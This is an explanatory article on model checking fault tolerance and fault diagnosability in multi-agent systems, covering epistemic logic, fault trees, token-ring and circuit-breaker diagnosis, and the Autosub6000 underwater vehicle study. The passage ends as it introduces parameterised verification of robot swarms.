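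In one run where no fault can occur, the sender's bit is 1, the channel delivers it, and the acknowledgement comes back. The sender's local state is now "bit 1, acknowledgement", the same as at moment 2 of the faulty run. Because moment 2 is reachable, the sender cannot rule it out, and the receiver does not know the bit there. So even in the fault-free run, the sender does not know that the receiver knows the bit. Here `fault` is false, `recack` is true and φ is false, so AG(¬fault → φ) should also be false.

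The paper's explanation would be correct for a purely temporal requirement. The injector never changes `fault`, so temporal operators evaluated in a fault-free state reach only fault-free states. In those states, for example, an acknowledgement always means that the receiver's stored value is correct. But the operator K also reaches states from faulty runs, and the condition ¬fault at the front of the formula does not prevent this.

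The reported answer may have come from checking the nominal model, or a version of the faulty model in which agents consider only fault-free states possible, since it would be correct for either. The program that produced it may also have differed from the printed one. Ezekiel and Lomuscio published an expanded journal version in 2017, but it is unclear whether that version corrects or explains the result. Anyone with MCMAS and the compiler could rerun the check in a few moments.

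Lomuscio and Marek Sergot had already reached the conclusion that follows from the definition. In *The bit transmission problem revisited* (2002), they added faults to this protocol by hand. Their *Deontic Interpreted Systems* reports that if the receiver may send an acknowledgement too early, an acknowledgement no longer guarantees that the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. If the receiver's only fault is that it sometimes fails to acknowledge a bit, any acknowledgement that does arrive is still reliable evidence that the receiver knows the bit.

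This weakening of knowledge is reasonable, but if an engineer models enough faults, the agents know almost nothing. An agent whose only pressure sensor might be broken never knows the pressure, even on a flight where the sensor works.

Lomuscio and Sergot's answer was a second operator for what an agent knows assuming that another agent is working correctly. Governatori, Lomuscio and Sergot define it almost the same way as K in *A tableux system for Deontic Interpreted Systems*, but count only states in which the other agent is in one of its correct local states. In Lomuscio and Sergot's version of the protocol, a sender that has received an acknowledgement does know, assuming that the receiver works correctly, that the receiver knows the bit. Raimondi and Lomuscio later checked the protocol with faults by computer in *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking*, using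 a logic with an operator for correct behaviour.

In the compiler's model, the receiver needs this assumption too, because the fault leaves it in an ordinary local state where it cannot tell a real 0 from a mistake. Lomuscio and Sergot avoided this problem by giving the receiver separate local states for wrongly sent acknowledgements. For φ to be true in the compiler's model, both of its operators would have to exclude faulty runs.

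If the sender's knowledge depends on the assumption that the receiver is working correctly, the sender may "know" something false when the receiver has malfunctioned. The operator for knowledge under an assumption is still useful to an engineer because it identifies which component the sender is relying on. Lomuscio and Sergot also added a controller that blocks premature acknowledgements. This restored reliable communication, but the sender's conclusion then depended on the controller working correctly.

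### Fault trees and cut sets

When a model contains several faults, an engineer will want to know which combinations are dangerous. These are usually presented in a fault tree. The tree has an undesirable event at the top, such as the loss of all braking, and the faults that cause it below, joined by AND and OR gates.

Consider a simplified version of the aircraft's brakes with five possible faults:

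- G: the green pump fails.
- N: the normal line's valve sticks closed.
- B: the blue pump fails.
- C: the accumulator fails.
- A: the alternate line's valve sticks closed.

The normal line loses pressure if G or N occurs. The alternate line loses it if A occurs, or if B and C both occur. A cut set is a combination of faults that causes the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller subset of it does. Of the 32 combinations of these faults, 15 cause a loss of braking. Only four are minimal: {G, A}, {N, A}, {G, B, C} and {N, B, C}. The other eleven each contain at least one of these four.

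A model checker can find the cut sets by checking the requirement once for each combination. For two faults *j* and *k*, Ezekiel and Lomuscio use the formula

AG((¬faultyⱼ ∧ faultyₖ) → φ)

which asks whether φ holds in runs where only fault *k* can occur. If it fails, {*k*} is a cut set. The number of combinations doubles with each fault, so twenty faults have over a million. A tool that starts with the smallest sets can skip any larger set that contains a known cut set, provided that extra faults never help. Occasionally they do. If a signal passes through two components and both constantly invert it, the errors cancel out. For this reason, Ezekiel and Lomuscio's method can mark each fault as present, absent or irrelevant, and a cause can take the form "fault 1 without fault 3".

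The layout of the tree also matters to its readers. FSAP/NuSMV-SA listed the minimal cut sets under a single OR gate. For the brakes, this gives four AND gates with ten entries in all. An engineer would more likely draw one AND gate over the two lines, with each line's causes below it. That tree needs only five entries and follows the layout of the brakes. Joshi and Heimdahl criticized the tool's flat trees on these grounds, although both forms are logically equivalent.

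Minimal cut sets can also be used to calculate the probability that Joshi and Heimdahl had set aside. Suppose the five faults are independent and each has a probability of 10⁻⁴ per flight. The two pairs then contribute about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the two triples about 2 × 10⁻¹², so the total is about a twenty-fifth of the permitted 5 × 10⁻⁷. The weak point of this calculation is the assumption of independence. If a burst tyre can cut both lines at once, with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight, its probability alone is twice the limit. A model checker will find this event only if someone has included it in the model as a fault.

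Requirements about knowledge need more care because the formula above restricts the runs in which φ has to hold, but K still ranges over states in the excluded runs. For the bit-transmission protocol with the inversion fault, φ fails even in fault-free runs, so the empty set would count as a cut set. Since the empty set is a subset of every other set, it would be the only minimal cut set, and the fault tree would identify no faults as causes. Compiling a separate model for each combination of faults, containing only those faults, is safer.

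### Injecting faults into a running agent

In its older use, fault injection is a form of testing in which engineers disturb a running system and watch what happens. *An agent model for fault-tolerant systems* (Zorzo and Meneguzzi, 2005) applies this to a BDI agent that makes its own plans. The tool keeps one description of the simulated world and another of the world as the agent sees it. The tester can change the world, so that the agent faces a broken machine, or change only the agent's view, so that it acts on a false belief. The tester can also make an action fail and decide whether the agent finds out.

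The agent in their example runs a factory cell with a table, two presses, a conveyor belt and a robot with two arms. When a metal plate arrives, the agent plans to lift it from the table, load it into press 1 and press it. After the robot lifts the plate, the tester makes press 1 fail. The agent notices that it can no longer carry out the next action, makes a new plan and uses press 2. If the arm holding the plate fails instead, the plate is stuck and no plan can succeed. Other injected faults revealed badly modelled agents, some of which failed catastrophically.

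This kind of testing runs the agent's real planner and interpreter and needs no model of every state they can reach, but it covers only the faults that someone decides to try. The cell has seven components that can fail, and processing a plate takes five actions. If each component either keeps working or fails for good before one of those actions, a single plate has 6⁷ = 279,936 cases, not counting false beliefs. In *Model Checking a Fault-Tolerant Startup Algorithm*, Steiner, Rushby and colleagues (2004) instead used what they called exhaustive fault simulation. They specified what a faulty component could do to the rest of the system and had a model checker try every possible scenario, so they did not have to think of the right ones themselves.

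The factory example contains a mistake that is easy to miss in tests. The paper's rule for unloading a press marks the plate as empty instead of the press. This may be a misprint, but an agent that followed the rule as written would never again treat that press as free. It could process two plates, one in each press, and would then have nowhere to put the third. A model checker would find the problem in a model with three plates and no injected faults.

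## Checking whether agents can diagnose a fault

In the aircraft brakes of the previous section, every part of the alternate line can fail without affecting braking as long as the normal line works, so the system tolerates these faults. But if nobody notices them, the aircraft keeps flying without a backup, and the next fault on the normal line leaves it with no brakes. An agent can also notice a fault that it cannot tolerate, such as the failure of a robot arm holding the only plate. Engineers therefore check tolerance and diagnosis separately.

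### The classical definition

In *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models*, Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1996) treat a failure as an event that no sensor reports directly. A system is diagnosable if an observer can detect every such event within a finite delay, using only the events it can see. Their 1995 companion paper defines this formally by requiring a number *d* such that, once *d* steps have passed since the failure, every run with the same observations also contains the failure.

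Their simplest example has a pump, a valve and a controller. One sensor detects pressure at the pump, and another detects flow through the valve. If the pump is running and the controller has opened the valve, pressure without flow means that the valve has stuck shut. While the pump is off, there is no pressure or flow whatever the valve does, so the sensors cannot reveal that fault. A pump that fails in the off position therefore hides any later fault in the valve.

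### Diagnosis as knowledge

Ezekiel and Lomuscio express diagnosability with the knowledge operator and the propositions that their fault injector supplies. For agent *i* and fault *j*, the formula is:

¬E(¬injectedⱼ U (injectedⱼ ∧ ¬AF Kᵢ(injectingⱼ ∨ stoppedⱼ)))

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- injectingⱼ ∨ stoppedⱼ: fault *j* can occur now, or it has occurred and can no longer do so.
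- Kᵢ(…): agent *i* knows this.
- ¬AF Kᵢ(…): on at least one run from here, agent *i* never comes to know it.
- injectedⱼ ∧ …: fault *j* is occurring now.
- ¬injectedⱼ U …: it has not occurred before, so this is its first occurrence.
- ¬E(…): no run of the system fits this description.

The formula means that whenever fault *j* first occurs, agent *i* is certain to find out. An agent that knows the innermost disjunction knows that the fault has occurred, even though injectingⱼ can be true before any fault has occurred. This is because the compiler gives every run a fault-free counterpart that is identical up to the first fault. If fault *j* had not yet occurred in some state that looks the same to the agent, the agent could not rule out the counterpart, in which both parts of the disjunction are false. It would then not know the disjunction.

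In the bit-transmission protocol, a formula about fault-free runs failed because K also covers faulty runs. Diagnosis requires K to cover both kinds of run, since an agent has diagnosed a fault only if its local state could not have arisen without one.

The formula requires the agent to know about the fault at only one moment. Suppose a warning light flashes once. An agent that does not store the flash in its local state knows about the fault for one step and then forgets it, but the formula is still true. Sampath and colleagues' observer remembers everything it has seen, so it never loses a diagnosis.

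### Finding the smallest group of faults

An agent often does not need to know exactly which fault has occurred. In a network, a severe fault may require a router to bypass a workstation, while resending a message may be enough for any of several intermittent faults. Ezekiel and Lomuscio's 2010 algorithm therefore looks for the smallest groups of faults that an agent can identify. An agent identifies a group if, after fault *j* first occurs, it eventually knows that at least one fault in the group has occurred. For each agent and each fault *j*, the algorithm works as follows:

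1. List the groups that contain *j*, from smallest to largest.
2. Skip any group that contains a smaller group already found, since the agent can certainly identify the larger one too.
3. Use MCMAS to check each remaining group, and keep those that pass.

For example, an agent might fire a thruster regularly and read a flow meter and a thermometer. Three lasting faults can occur: the valve sticks shut (V), the fuel line blocks (L) or the heater fails (H). V and L each stop the flow, and H lowers the temperature.

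| Fault | Groups checked | Groups skipped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | {V} fails, {V, L} passes, {V, H} fails | {V, L, H} | {V, L} |
| L | {L} fails, {V, L} passes, {L, H} fails | {V, L, H} | {V, L} |
| H | {H} passes | {V, H}, {L, H}, {V, L, H} | {H} |

When the valve sticks, the agent can tell that either the valve or the line is at fault, but not which one. That is enough if the remedy for both is to switch to a spare thruster, but if an astronaut has to bring the right part, the designers need another sensor.

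With *m* faults, each fault belongs to 2^(*m*−1) groups, so each agent could need up to *m* × 2^(*m*−1) checks. That is 12 for three faults, 5,120 for ten and about 10.5 million for twenty. Skipping helps only when the agent can identify a small group. For example, a second agent that reads only the thermometer fails all four checks for V and all four for L. Checking the largest group first would avoid most of these checks, because an agent that cannot identify the group of all faults cannot identify any smaller group.

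The algorithm can also return several groups for one fault. In an example from Ezekiel and Lomuscio with faults *j*, *k*, *l* and *m*, the agent can identify both {*j*, *k*} and {*j*, *l*, *m*} after *j* occurs. If the agent remembers both conclusions, it knows that either *j* has occurred, or *k* has occurred together with *l* or *m*.

The report shows what an agent can work out on every run, so the agent may do better on some runs. Ezekiel and Lomuscio infer that every run also has a moment when the agent knows the fault is in the reported group but has not narrowed it further. This does not follow, because a smaller group fails the check if there is even one run where the agent does not narrow the fault to it, and on another run the agent may identify the exact fault at once.

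### Six nodes on a token ring

Ezekiel and Lomuscio tried the algorithm on the IEEE 802.5 token ring, a protocol for local networks in which the nodes pass a token around a circle. Their model has six nodes. Node 1 is the active monitor, which handles soft faults, those the network can resolve without disconnecting a node. The other five are standby monitors, which check themselves and their nearest upstream neighbour for hard faults. A hard fault requires the network to disconnect and bypass the node.

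They injected four faults: a soft fault in which node 2 stops sending, and hard faults in which node 3 stops sending, node 4 stops receiving and node 6 stops sending. The report contained four main findings:

- The active monitor can tell that node 2's soft fault is a soft or hard fault, but not which.
- No other node can diagnose the soft fault.
- Every monitor can diagnose a hard fault that affects itself or its nearest upstream neighbour.
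- Every monitor can tell that a hard fault has occurred somewhere on the ring.

Ezekiel and Lomuscio conclude that the protocol diagnoses faults accurately, because each node learns what it needs for its own part in the recovery. They wrote no formulas by hand, but they still had to compare the report with what each node needs to know. None of the four faults affects node 1, the only node that can diagnose soft faults, so the study does not show what happens when that node fails.

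The model has about 230,000 reachable states, and the analysis took about 22 minutes and used about 57 MB of memory on a desktop processor. Six agents and four faults require at most 192 checks, so each check took at least about seven seconds on average. Ten faults would require up to 30,720 checks, which would take up to two and a half days at seven seconds each, even if the extra faults did not enlarge the model.

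### Circuit breakers and Livingstone

Livingstone, from NASA's Ames Research Center, infers the condition of a machine from the commands the machine receives and the outputs it produces. *Applications of model checking for multi-agent systems* (Raimondi, Pecheur and Lomuscio, 2005) checks whether one of Livingstone's test models gives a diagnoser enough information to diagnose a fault. The model is a circuit with a power source, seven circuit breakers and four LEDs. Each breaker is on, off, tripped, blown or in an unknown faulty state, and other agents send it arbitrary commands. One diagnoser observes the power source's output, and another observes the LEDs.

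The requirement was that the two diagnosers, by pooling their information, always know whether the circuit contains a fault:

AG(D_Δ faulty ∨ D_Δ ¬faulty)

Here Δ is the pair of diagnosers and D_Δ is their distributed knowledge. The formula has no "eventually", so it allows no delay. MCMAS found it false because the diagnosers cannot distinguish a breaker that is off from one that is faulty.

An older method needs no knowledge operator. The engineer builds two copies of the circuit, forces their commands and outputs to match, and checks that one copy is never faulty while the other is working. This gave the same answer in NuSMV.

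| Tool | Average time | Boolean variables |
|---|---|---|
| MCMAS, one copy | 2.39 s | 90 |
| NuSMV, two copies | 10.47 s | 235 |

The tools solved different problems, as Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge. The diagnosers in MCMAS use only their current observations, while the two-copy method used with NuSMV assumes that they remember all their past observations too. The NuSMV result is therefore stronger, because it means that even perfect memory would not help. Raimondi and colleagues also had to translate the circuit into ISPL by hand, whereas an existing program produces the NuSMV version.

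They also checked whether, when there is a fault, the diagnosers know that the LEDs will come on again if the breakers work correctly. The answer was no, they explain, because the diagnosers cannot tell recoverable faults from permanent ones. The printed formula does not test this, because it considers only runs on which every breaker works from the start, so it can fail only because of a state in which all the breakers work.

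The two diagnosers in this study pool what they see, which real agents can do only if they communicate. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives an example of two observers who cannot communicate. After a fault, exactly one of them sees a signal, so one of them always learns of the fault. Before the fault, neither can confirm that no fault has occurred, because the other may already have seen the signal. By contrast, a single observer that can detect every fault within *D* steps can also confirm, on any fault-free run, that no fault had occurred as of *D* steps earlier.

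### Faults that show themselves by chance

Suppose a faulty pump makes an unmistakable noise with probability 0.1 at each step. The chance that it stays silent for 66 steps is below 0.1 per cent, and the chance that it does so forever is zero. Yet the fault is not diagnosable by the definitions above, because the model contains a run in which the pump stays silent forever. *Diagnosability in Concurrent Probabilistic Systems* (Huang, 2013) compares four notions of diagnosability, two of which ignore runs of probability zero.

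| Notion | Runs that count | What the observer must reach | Complexity according to Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | All | Certainty | NL-complete |
| A | A set with probability 1 | Certainty | PTIME-complete |
| P | All | Probability 1 | In PSPACE |
| AA | A set with probability 1 | Probability 1 | Open |

The noisy pump satisfies A but not L. For P, Huang uses a machine that fails with probability 0.1 in each round and looks the same whether or not it has failed. The observer is never certain, but after 66 rounds the probability of a failure is above 99.9 per cent. This probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. Huang's argument relies on the limit, but the formula as written requires a probability of exactly 1 at some moment, so the machine does not satisfy it. In practice, an engineer would choose a threshold for raising the alarm.

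NL is the class of problems that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve with very little memory, and all of them can be solved in polynomial time. The test for L looks for two runs with the same observations, one faulty and one fault-free, that can continue together in a loop. A model with 1,000 states has a million pairs of states to search.

Huang's polynomial-time algorithm for A also works with pairs of runs, but it can give the wrong answer. For example, a machine might toss a hidden coin in every round and display the result, whether or not it has a fault. No observer can ever diagnose the fault. The algorithm looks for a set of pairs in which the two runs can stay forever, however the coins fall. Because the two coins are independent, the displays sooner or later differ, so the algorithm finds no such set and reports that the fault is diagnosable. Huang's paper therefore does not establish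 that A can be checked in polynomial time. One remedy is to track all the matching fault-free runs at once, but the number of possible sets of states grows exponentially with the size of the model.

### From enough information to an alarm

A successful diagnosability check, like any result about ascribed knowledge, does not mean that the agent's program diagnoses the fault. A programmer still has to write the code that adds the belief `broken(t1)`, which triggers a BDI agent's plan for a broken thruster.

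A computer can also generate the diagnosis program. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) describes a method in which the program tracks every state the machine could be in, given the observations so far, and raises an alarm when the fault has occurred in all of them. In the thruster example, a loss of flow could mean a stuck valve or a blocked line, so the program can report that at least one of these faults has occurred, but not that the valve is stuck.

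Thales Alenia Space evaluated the method on a model of the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter with 11 components and 10 faults. The generated diagnoser had 754 states. Most of the faults were not diagnosable on every run. Bozzano and colleagues compare them to a burnt-out light bulb, which nobody can detect until someone tries to switch it on. Their diagnoser therefore raises an alarm whenever the observations establish that a fault has occurred. A good program may still usually catch a fault that fails the diagnosability check.

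The word "eventually" in these formulas also sets no deadline. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that works like a lamp which always turns red after a fault, but can take any length of time to do so. The observer always finds out about the fault, but no deadline holds for every run. The example needs a fairness condition to guarantee that the lamp turns red. Bollig explains that in a finite model without such conditions, eventual diagnosis implies diagnosis within some fixed number of steps. For an agent whose knowledge depends only on its local state, that number is at most the number of reachable states, because a longer delay would repeat a state and could then go on forever. For a model the size of the token ring, this guarantees a diagnosis only within about 230,000 steps.

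An engineer who needs a diagnosis within *D* steps can put the deadline in the formula:

□(f → ◇≤D K ◆f)

Here ◆f means that the fault f is occurring now or occurred earlier, and ◇≤D means "within *D* steps". Bollig and colleagues prove that the formula holds exactly when there is a diagnoser that never gives a false alarm and always raises an alarm within *D* steps of a fault. They also prove that model checking is EXPSPACE-complete for the part of their logic in which no formula describes what one agent knows about another's knowledge, so it is impractical for large models in the worst case. For the formula above, however, Bollig gives a test that takes time polynomial in the size of the model and in *D*.

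## The Autosub6000 submarine study

Ezekiel and Lomuscio first tried their fault injection compiler on network protocols. In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle* (2011), they and their colleagues applied it to Autosub6000, an unmanned research submarine that can dive to 6,000 metres. They worked with engineers from the University of Southampton and the National Oceanography Centre, which runs the vehicle.

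### A vehicle that works alone

McPhail, in *Autosub6000*, describes a vehicle 5.5 metres long, meant to survey the seabed for up to several days while its ship works elsewhere. Nobody can repair it during a dive, and its crew may not even be in contact with it. In August 2004 an earlier vehicle, Autosub-2, was on its way back from a 24-hour mission under Arctic ice when a deep keel of drifting ice blocked its path. It found a way round after three attempts, as Pebody (2008) recounts in *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration*. The centre later lost Autosub-2 under an Antarctic ice shelf. (Ezekiel and colleagues credit Autosub6000 itself with missions under ice, but those belong to its predecessors. Autosub6000 first went to sea in September 2007.)

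The operators write a script for each mission. Ernits, Dearden and Pebody explain in *Formal Methods for Automated Diagnosis of Autosub 6000* that each step waits for an event and then issues commands. One step might wait for a position fix, then set the motor to 320 watts and the depth to 2,000 metres. The operators can add up to two termination scripts, alternative endings triggered by chosen events. Obstacle avoidance runs at a lower level than the script, and the script can only respond to its results.

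### From a Simulink model to 27 agents

The study used the integrity and fault assessment system (IFAS), a process developed at Southampton by Molnar and Veres. It has five stages:

1. Engineers model the vehicle in Simulink and Stateflow, a companion tool for drawing state machines.
2. They reduce continuous quantities to discrete states, and a compiler translates the result into ISPL.
3. They write the requirements as formulas.
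4. MCMAS checks the formulas.
5. If a formula fails, the engineers use the counterexample to correct the model, and check again.

The compiler in the second stage comes from Molnar and Veres's *Verification of autonomous underwater vehicles using formal logic* (2009). Molnar and Veres also represented the human interface as an agent. Ezekiel and colleagues added fault injection to the third stage.

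Molnar and Veres (2011), in *Hybrid Automata Dicretising Agents for Formal Modelling of Robots*, give the theory behind the reduction to discrete states. They model each physical process as a hybrid automaton, then replace the automaton with an agent whose states and events are yes-or-no statements about the continuous quantities. A battery's voltage, for example, might become a statement that it is below a set level. The modelled battery can then go from normal to low, but the model no longer contains the rate at which it drains or the energy left for the ascent.

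Molnar and Veres state a theorem that every system of such agents has a matching transition system, where each step in either system corresponds to a step in the other. They omit the proof for lack of space. The theorem does not guarantee a finite transition system, which MCMAS requires, or establish whether the statements chosen for Autosub6000 were detailed enough.

The team built the Autosub6000 model by studying the existing design and consulting its engineers, and then simulated it extensively. The model file had 15,000 lines, which the compiler turned into 27 agents, including the mission controller, the battery monitor, the echosounder that looks ahead for obstacles, the emergency abort system, the sea and a person watching from the ship. Several agents handle obstacle avoidance. One makes the vehicle turn round, retreat to a safe distance and try a parallel track, while others time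 the manoeuvre and count the retreats.

### Thirteen faults and 47 billion states

With the vehicle's engineers, the team chose thirteen faults and used the compiler to add them to the model. The paper lists nine, given here with shorter names:

| Name | What happens |
|---|---|
| low | Battery power is low |
| timeout | Obstacle avoidance has gone on too long |
| retries | The vehicle has retreated too many times |
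| nodemand | Obstacle avoidance has no demands to send to the position control |
| noavoid | The horizontal avoidance strategy fails to avoid an obstacle |
| object | The echosounder has detected an object ahead |
| ice | The vehicle has reached its minimum clearance below the ice |
| floor | The vehicle has reached its minimum altitude above the seabed |
| seen | The person on the ship sees that the vehicle appears faulty |

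To check that the faults behaved as intended, the team translated the faulty model back into a Stateflow diagram and inspected it. They then wrote 85 formulas using Ezekiel and Lomuscio's patterns for tolerance, recovery and diagnosis.

The faulty model has about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ reachable states, out of 6.2 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. That is about 200,000 times as many reachable states as the token ring in the previous section, yet MCMAS checked all 85 formulas in just under two hours, an average of about 85 seconds each. It used about 203 MB of memory, because its decision diagrams represent over 200 states per byte. For engineers, the study's most encouraging result is that a model of a whole vehicle's decision-making, with thirteen faults, was small enough to check repeatedly on an ordinary computer of the time.

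### Ending a mission

The paper prints five of the formulas, and MCMAS reported all five as true. The first concerns a low battery:

AG((¬faulty(seen) ∧ stopped(low)) → AF mte1)

Here mte1 is the first "mission termination exception", the state in which the mission controller begins an alternative ending. In runs where the person on the ship cannot see a fault, the controller is certain to reach mte1 once the low-power fault has occurred and stopped. The formula excludes runs where the person can see a fault, presumably because they can then have a beacon lowered to guide the vehicle home.

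The word "stopped" limits this result because it suits only an injector that sets the battery to low and then does nothing more. If the injector kept acting for the rest of the run, stopped(low) would never be true, and the formula would hold whatever the vehicle did. Ezekiel and colleagues do not report which timing they chose. The formula also sets no deadline and covers only the start of the ending, so it does not show that the vehicle has enough power to reach the surface.

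The second formula concerns what the mission controller, M, knows at that point. Let occ(*x*) stand for injecting(*x*) ∨ stopped(*x*), the expression that Ezekiel and Lomuscio use for diagnosis:

AG(mte1 → (K_M(occ(low) ∨ occ(timeout) ∨ occ(retries) ∨ occ(nodemand) ∨ occ(noavoid)) ∧ ¬K_M occ(low) ∧ ¬K_M occ(timeout) ∧ ¬K_M occ(retries) ∧ ¬K_M occ(nodemand) ∧ ¬K_M occ(noavoid)))

Whenever the controller is in mte1, it knows that at least one of the five problems has occurred, but it does not know which. Ezekiel and colleagues take this as evidence that the controller can diagnose low power or a failure of obstacle avoidance.

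Because mte1 is one of the controller's own states, the controller knows in mte1 whatever is true whenever it is in that state. So the positive half just means that the controller never begins this ending unless one of the five problems has occurred.

The negative half shows that the controller's state does not record which problem started the ending, so the same ending has to suit all five. That may be hard, because a vehicle with a low battery should surface soon, while one that has failed to get past an obstacle may have ice overhead. The formula does not show whether the controller can narrow the problem down to two, three or four candidates. Checking this would mean testing another 25 groups. Ezekiel and Lomuscio's algorithm for finding the smallest groups could have done this automatically, but the team had not yet tried it or the fault tree generator on Autosub6000.

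### Passing on news of an obstacle

The other three formulas follow information through the vehicle. The first of them concerns the echosounder, S, and the horizontal avoidance strategy, H:

¬E(¬K_S occ(object) U (K_S occ(object) ∧ ¬AF K_H(occ(object) ∨ (occ(ice) ∧ occ(floor)))))

This formula has the same form as the diagnosability formula. When the echosounder first knows that there is an object ahead, the avoidance strategy is certain to learn either that there is an object or that the vehicle has reached both its ice and seabed limits. The second alternative presumably describes a vehicle with no room to go over or under an obstacle. McPhail, Furlong and Pebody (2010), in *Low-altitude terrain following and collision avoidance*, report that the real vehicle flies over obstacles by default, and turns round and tries again only if that is impossible.

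The next formula requires the avoidance timer to learn the same thing once the avoidance strategy knows it. The last formula requires this of four agents at once: the timer, the retreat counter and the two agents that help the vehicle navigate to a safe distance. This makes the timer's formula redundant, because the timer is one of the four agents that must all know it.

A designer would want to know this, since a component that never receives information about an obstacle cannot help avoid it. But these formulas set no deadline either, and even at 1.3 metres a second, the lowest speed in its first deep trials, Autosub6000 travels 78 metres in a minute. The formulas also apply only to the first time the information appears in a run. Autosub-2 needed three attempts to get past the ice in 2004, so it would have been worth checking later encounters too.

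### Faults that are ordinary events

Of the nine listed "faults", only `nodemand` and `noavoid` resemble malfunctions. Many of the others are not faults in the sense used so far. An echosounder that detects an object is working correctly, and reaching a minimum altitude is a normal event for a survey vehicle. A low battery, a timeout and too many retreats are conditions the vehicle is designed to detect.

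The injector is still a convenient way to trigger such events at arbitrary moments, and responding correctly to all of them is a demanding test for a controller. But, as with the aircraft's radar, the test does not cover events that the sensors fail to report, such as an object the echosounder misses or a low battery hidden by a stuck voltage sensor. The four unlisted faults may include such failures.

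McPhail reports that during the first sea trials, the instrument that measures speed through the water became unreliable below about 1,000 metres, with readings biased towards zero. It depends on echoes from particles, mostly plankton, and there were too few of them at that depth. None of the nine listed faults represents a sensor that works near the surface but gives false readings at depth.

The paper also gives no results for the other 80 formulas, so readers cannot tell whether the final model failed any of them. That information would be the most useful to the vehicle's operators.

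### Errors in the model and errors in the controller

Checking uncovered errors, which Ezekiel and colleagues attribute to minor oversights in their analysis of the vehicle. For each one, they studied the counterexample alongside the Stateflow diagram and corrected the model. The compiler then injected the same faults into the corrected model and MCMAS rechecked the same formulas, so they did not have to rewrite the faults or the requirements. They expect an engineer assessing a new design to have much the same experience. They do not describe the errors, and they report no defect in Autosub6000 itself.

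An earlier project did find defects in a submarine's controller. O'Connor, Tangirala and colleagues (2006), in *A bottom-up approach to verification of hybrid model-based hierarchical controllers*, checked the mission controller of a survey vehicle one level at a time, starting at the bottom. They used UPPAAL, a model checker for state machines with clocks. When they checked a module, they replaced its neighbours with simple stand-ins that only exchanged the relevant commands. Holloway and Kumar (2007), in the project's final report, *DEPSCOR*, explain that the model left out the vehicle's motion but kept its timers.

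One module brought the vehicle to the surface for a satellite position fix. UPPAAL found that in one state the module did not respond to an order to abort the mission. It also found that the module could wrongly abort the component that had called it, because at one point it sent an abort signal instead of reporting that steering was finished.

These were errors in the controller because the model came directly from its design. The engineers drew the controller in a tool that generated the onboard code, and a converter translated the same drawings for UPPAAL. The Autosub6000 team instead reconstructed a model of an existing vehicle, so an error in the model might have been a mistake in the reconstruction, and the vehicle might have had an error that the model lacked. The two approaches would combine well. The earlier project did not inject faults, and the Autosub6000 compiler could have added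 them to a model taken directly from the design.

### What came afterwards

No published study seems to have repeated the whole chain on Autosub6000 or another submarine. One practical obstacle is that a result about one configuration may not hold for the next, because the operators change the settings and the mission script for every mission, and the script determines how the controller responds to events. Two hours of computing fits between dives, but Ernits and colleagues doubt that the people on a research cruise have the time or expertise to validate models by hand.

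In their own project on the same vehicle, they therefore generated part of the model from the script. They used Livingstone 2, a successor to NASA's Livingstone, to diagnose faults during the mission. *Automated Fault Diagnosis for an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (Dearden and Ernits, 2013) reports results from using Livingstone 2 on board. *Diagnosis of Autosub 6000 using Automatically Generated Software Models* shows that including the script reveals faults that a model of the hardware alone would miss.

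*Model Checking for Decision Making System of Long Endurance Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2021) later used MCMAS to check how an unmanned boat responds to malfunctions, collision risks and lost communications. The check took 0.632 seconds. The paper left an automatic translator from the design to future work, although Molnar and Veres had built one for Stateflow twelve years earlier.

Other researchers have used different tools. *Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2024) translates a vehicle's behaviour tree, which selects its next task, for the model checker nuXmv. Its battery requirement is stricter than the one for Autosub6000 because the vehicle must be holding its position whenever the battery is low, not just eventually. *Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (2023) assigns probabilities to events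 such as a thruster failure, which MCMAS cannot do.

The National Oceanography Centre also took part in a later project on a different submarine. *ACCESS* (2024) describes the project's assurance case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, which is built around a model in the robotics language RoboChart. The Last Response Engine, a component between the operator and the autopilot, is meant to prevent unsafe behaviour. Its model contains real-number parameters, which the model checker FDR cannot handle directly. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) therefore uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the component never deadlocks, or reaches a state with no possible next step. The proof is only two lines long because a ready-made proof method automates most of the steps. It avoids the reduction to a finite set of states that MCMAS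 required, but the property is much more modest than those checked for Autosub6000, because a component that never deadlocks can still fail to prevent a collision.

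## Fault tolerance in swarms of any size

Unlike the designers of Autosub6000, who knew which components it would have, the designers of a robot swarm often do not know how many robots will take part. The number can also change as robots break down or join. MCMAS checks one fixed size at a time, so checking a property for three, four and five robots does not prove that it holds for fifty.

A plan that works for a small swarm may fail for a larger one. Suppose the robots share a charging dock, a charge takes an hour and a battery lasts four hours. If five robots take turns, each is away from the dock for four hours between charges, and none runs flat. With six robots, the gap is five hours, so batteries run out before the robots can recharge. Checks with three, four and five robots would all succeed, although the plan fails for every larger swarm. Checking fifty robots directly is rarely possible.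 A robot on a grid of 25 cells, with four directions, two modes and one yes-or-no flag, has 400 local states, so fifty of them have about 1.3 × 10¹³⁰ joint states.

Faults make it even harder to verify a design for swarms of every size, because one faulty robot is a third of a swarm of three but only 2 per cent of a swarm of fifty. Engineers therefore usually ask what share of the swarm can fail.

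### One template, any number of robots

Parameterised model checking checks a system for every possible number of agents at once. The user describes one agent as a template and describes the environment separately. Let S(*n*) be the system made of *n* copies of the template together with one environment. The problem is to determine whether a property holds in S(*n*) for every *n*.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017), in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, use a version in which exactly one action happens at each step. It has one of three types:

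- Asynchronous: one robot, or the environment, acts alone.
- Agent-environment: one robot and the environment act together.
- Global-synchronous: all the robots and the environment act together, which is possible only if every one of them is ready.

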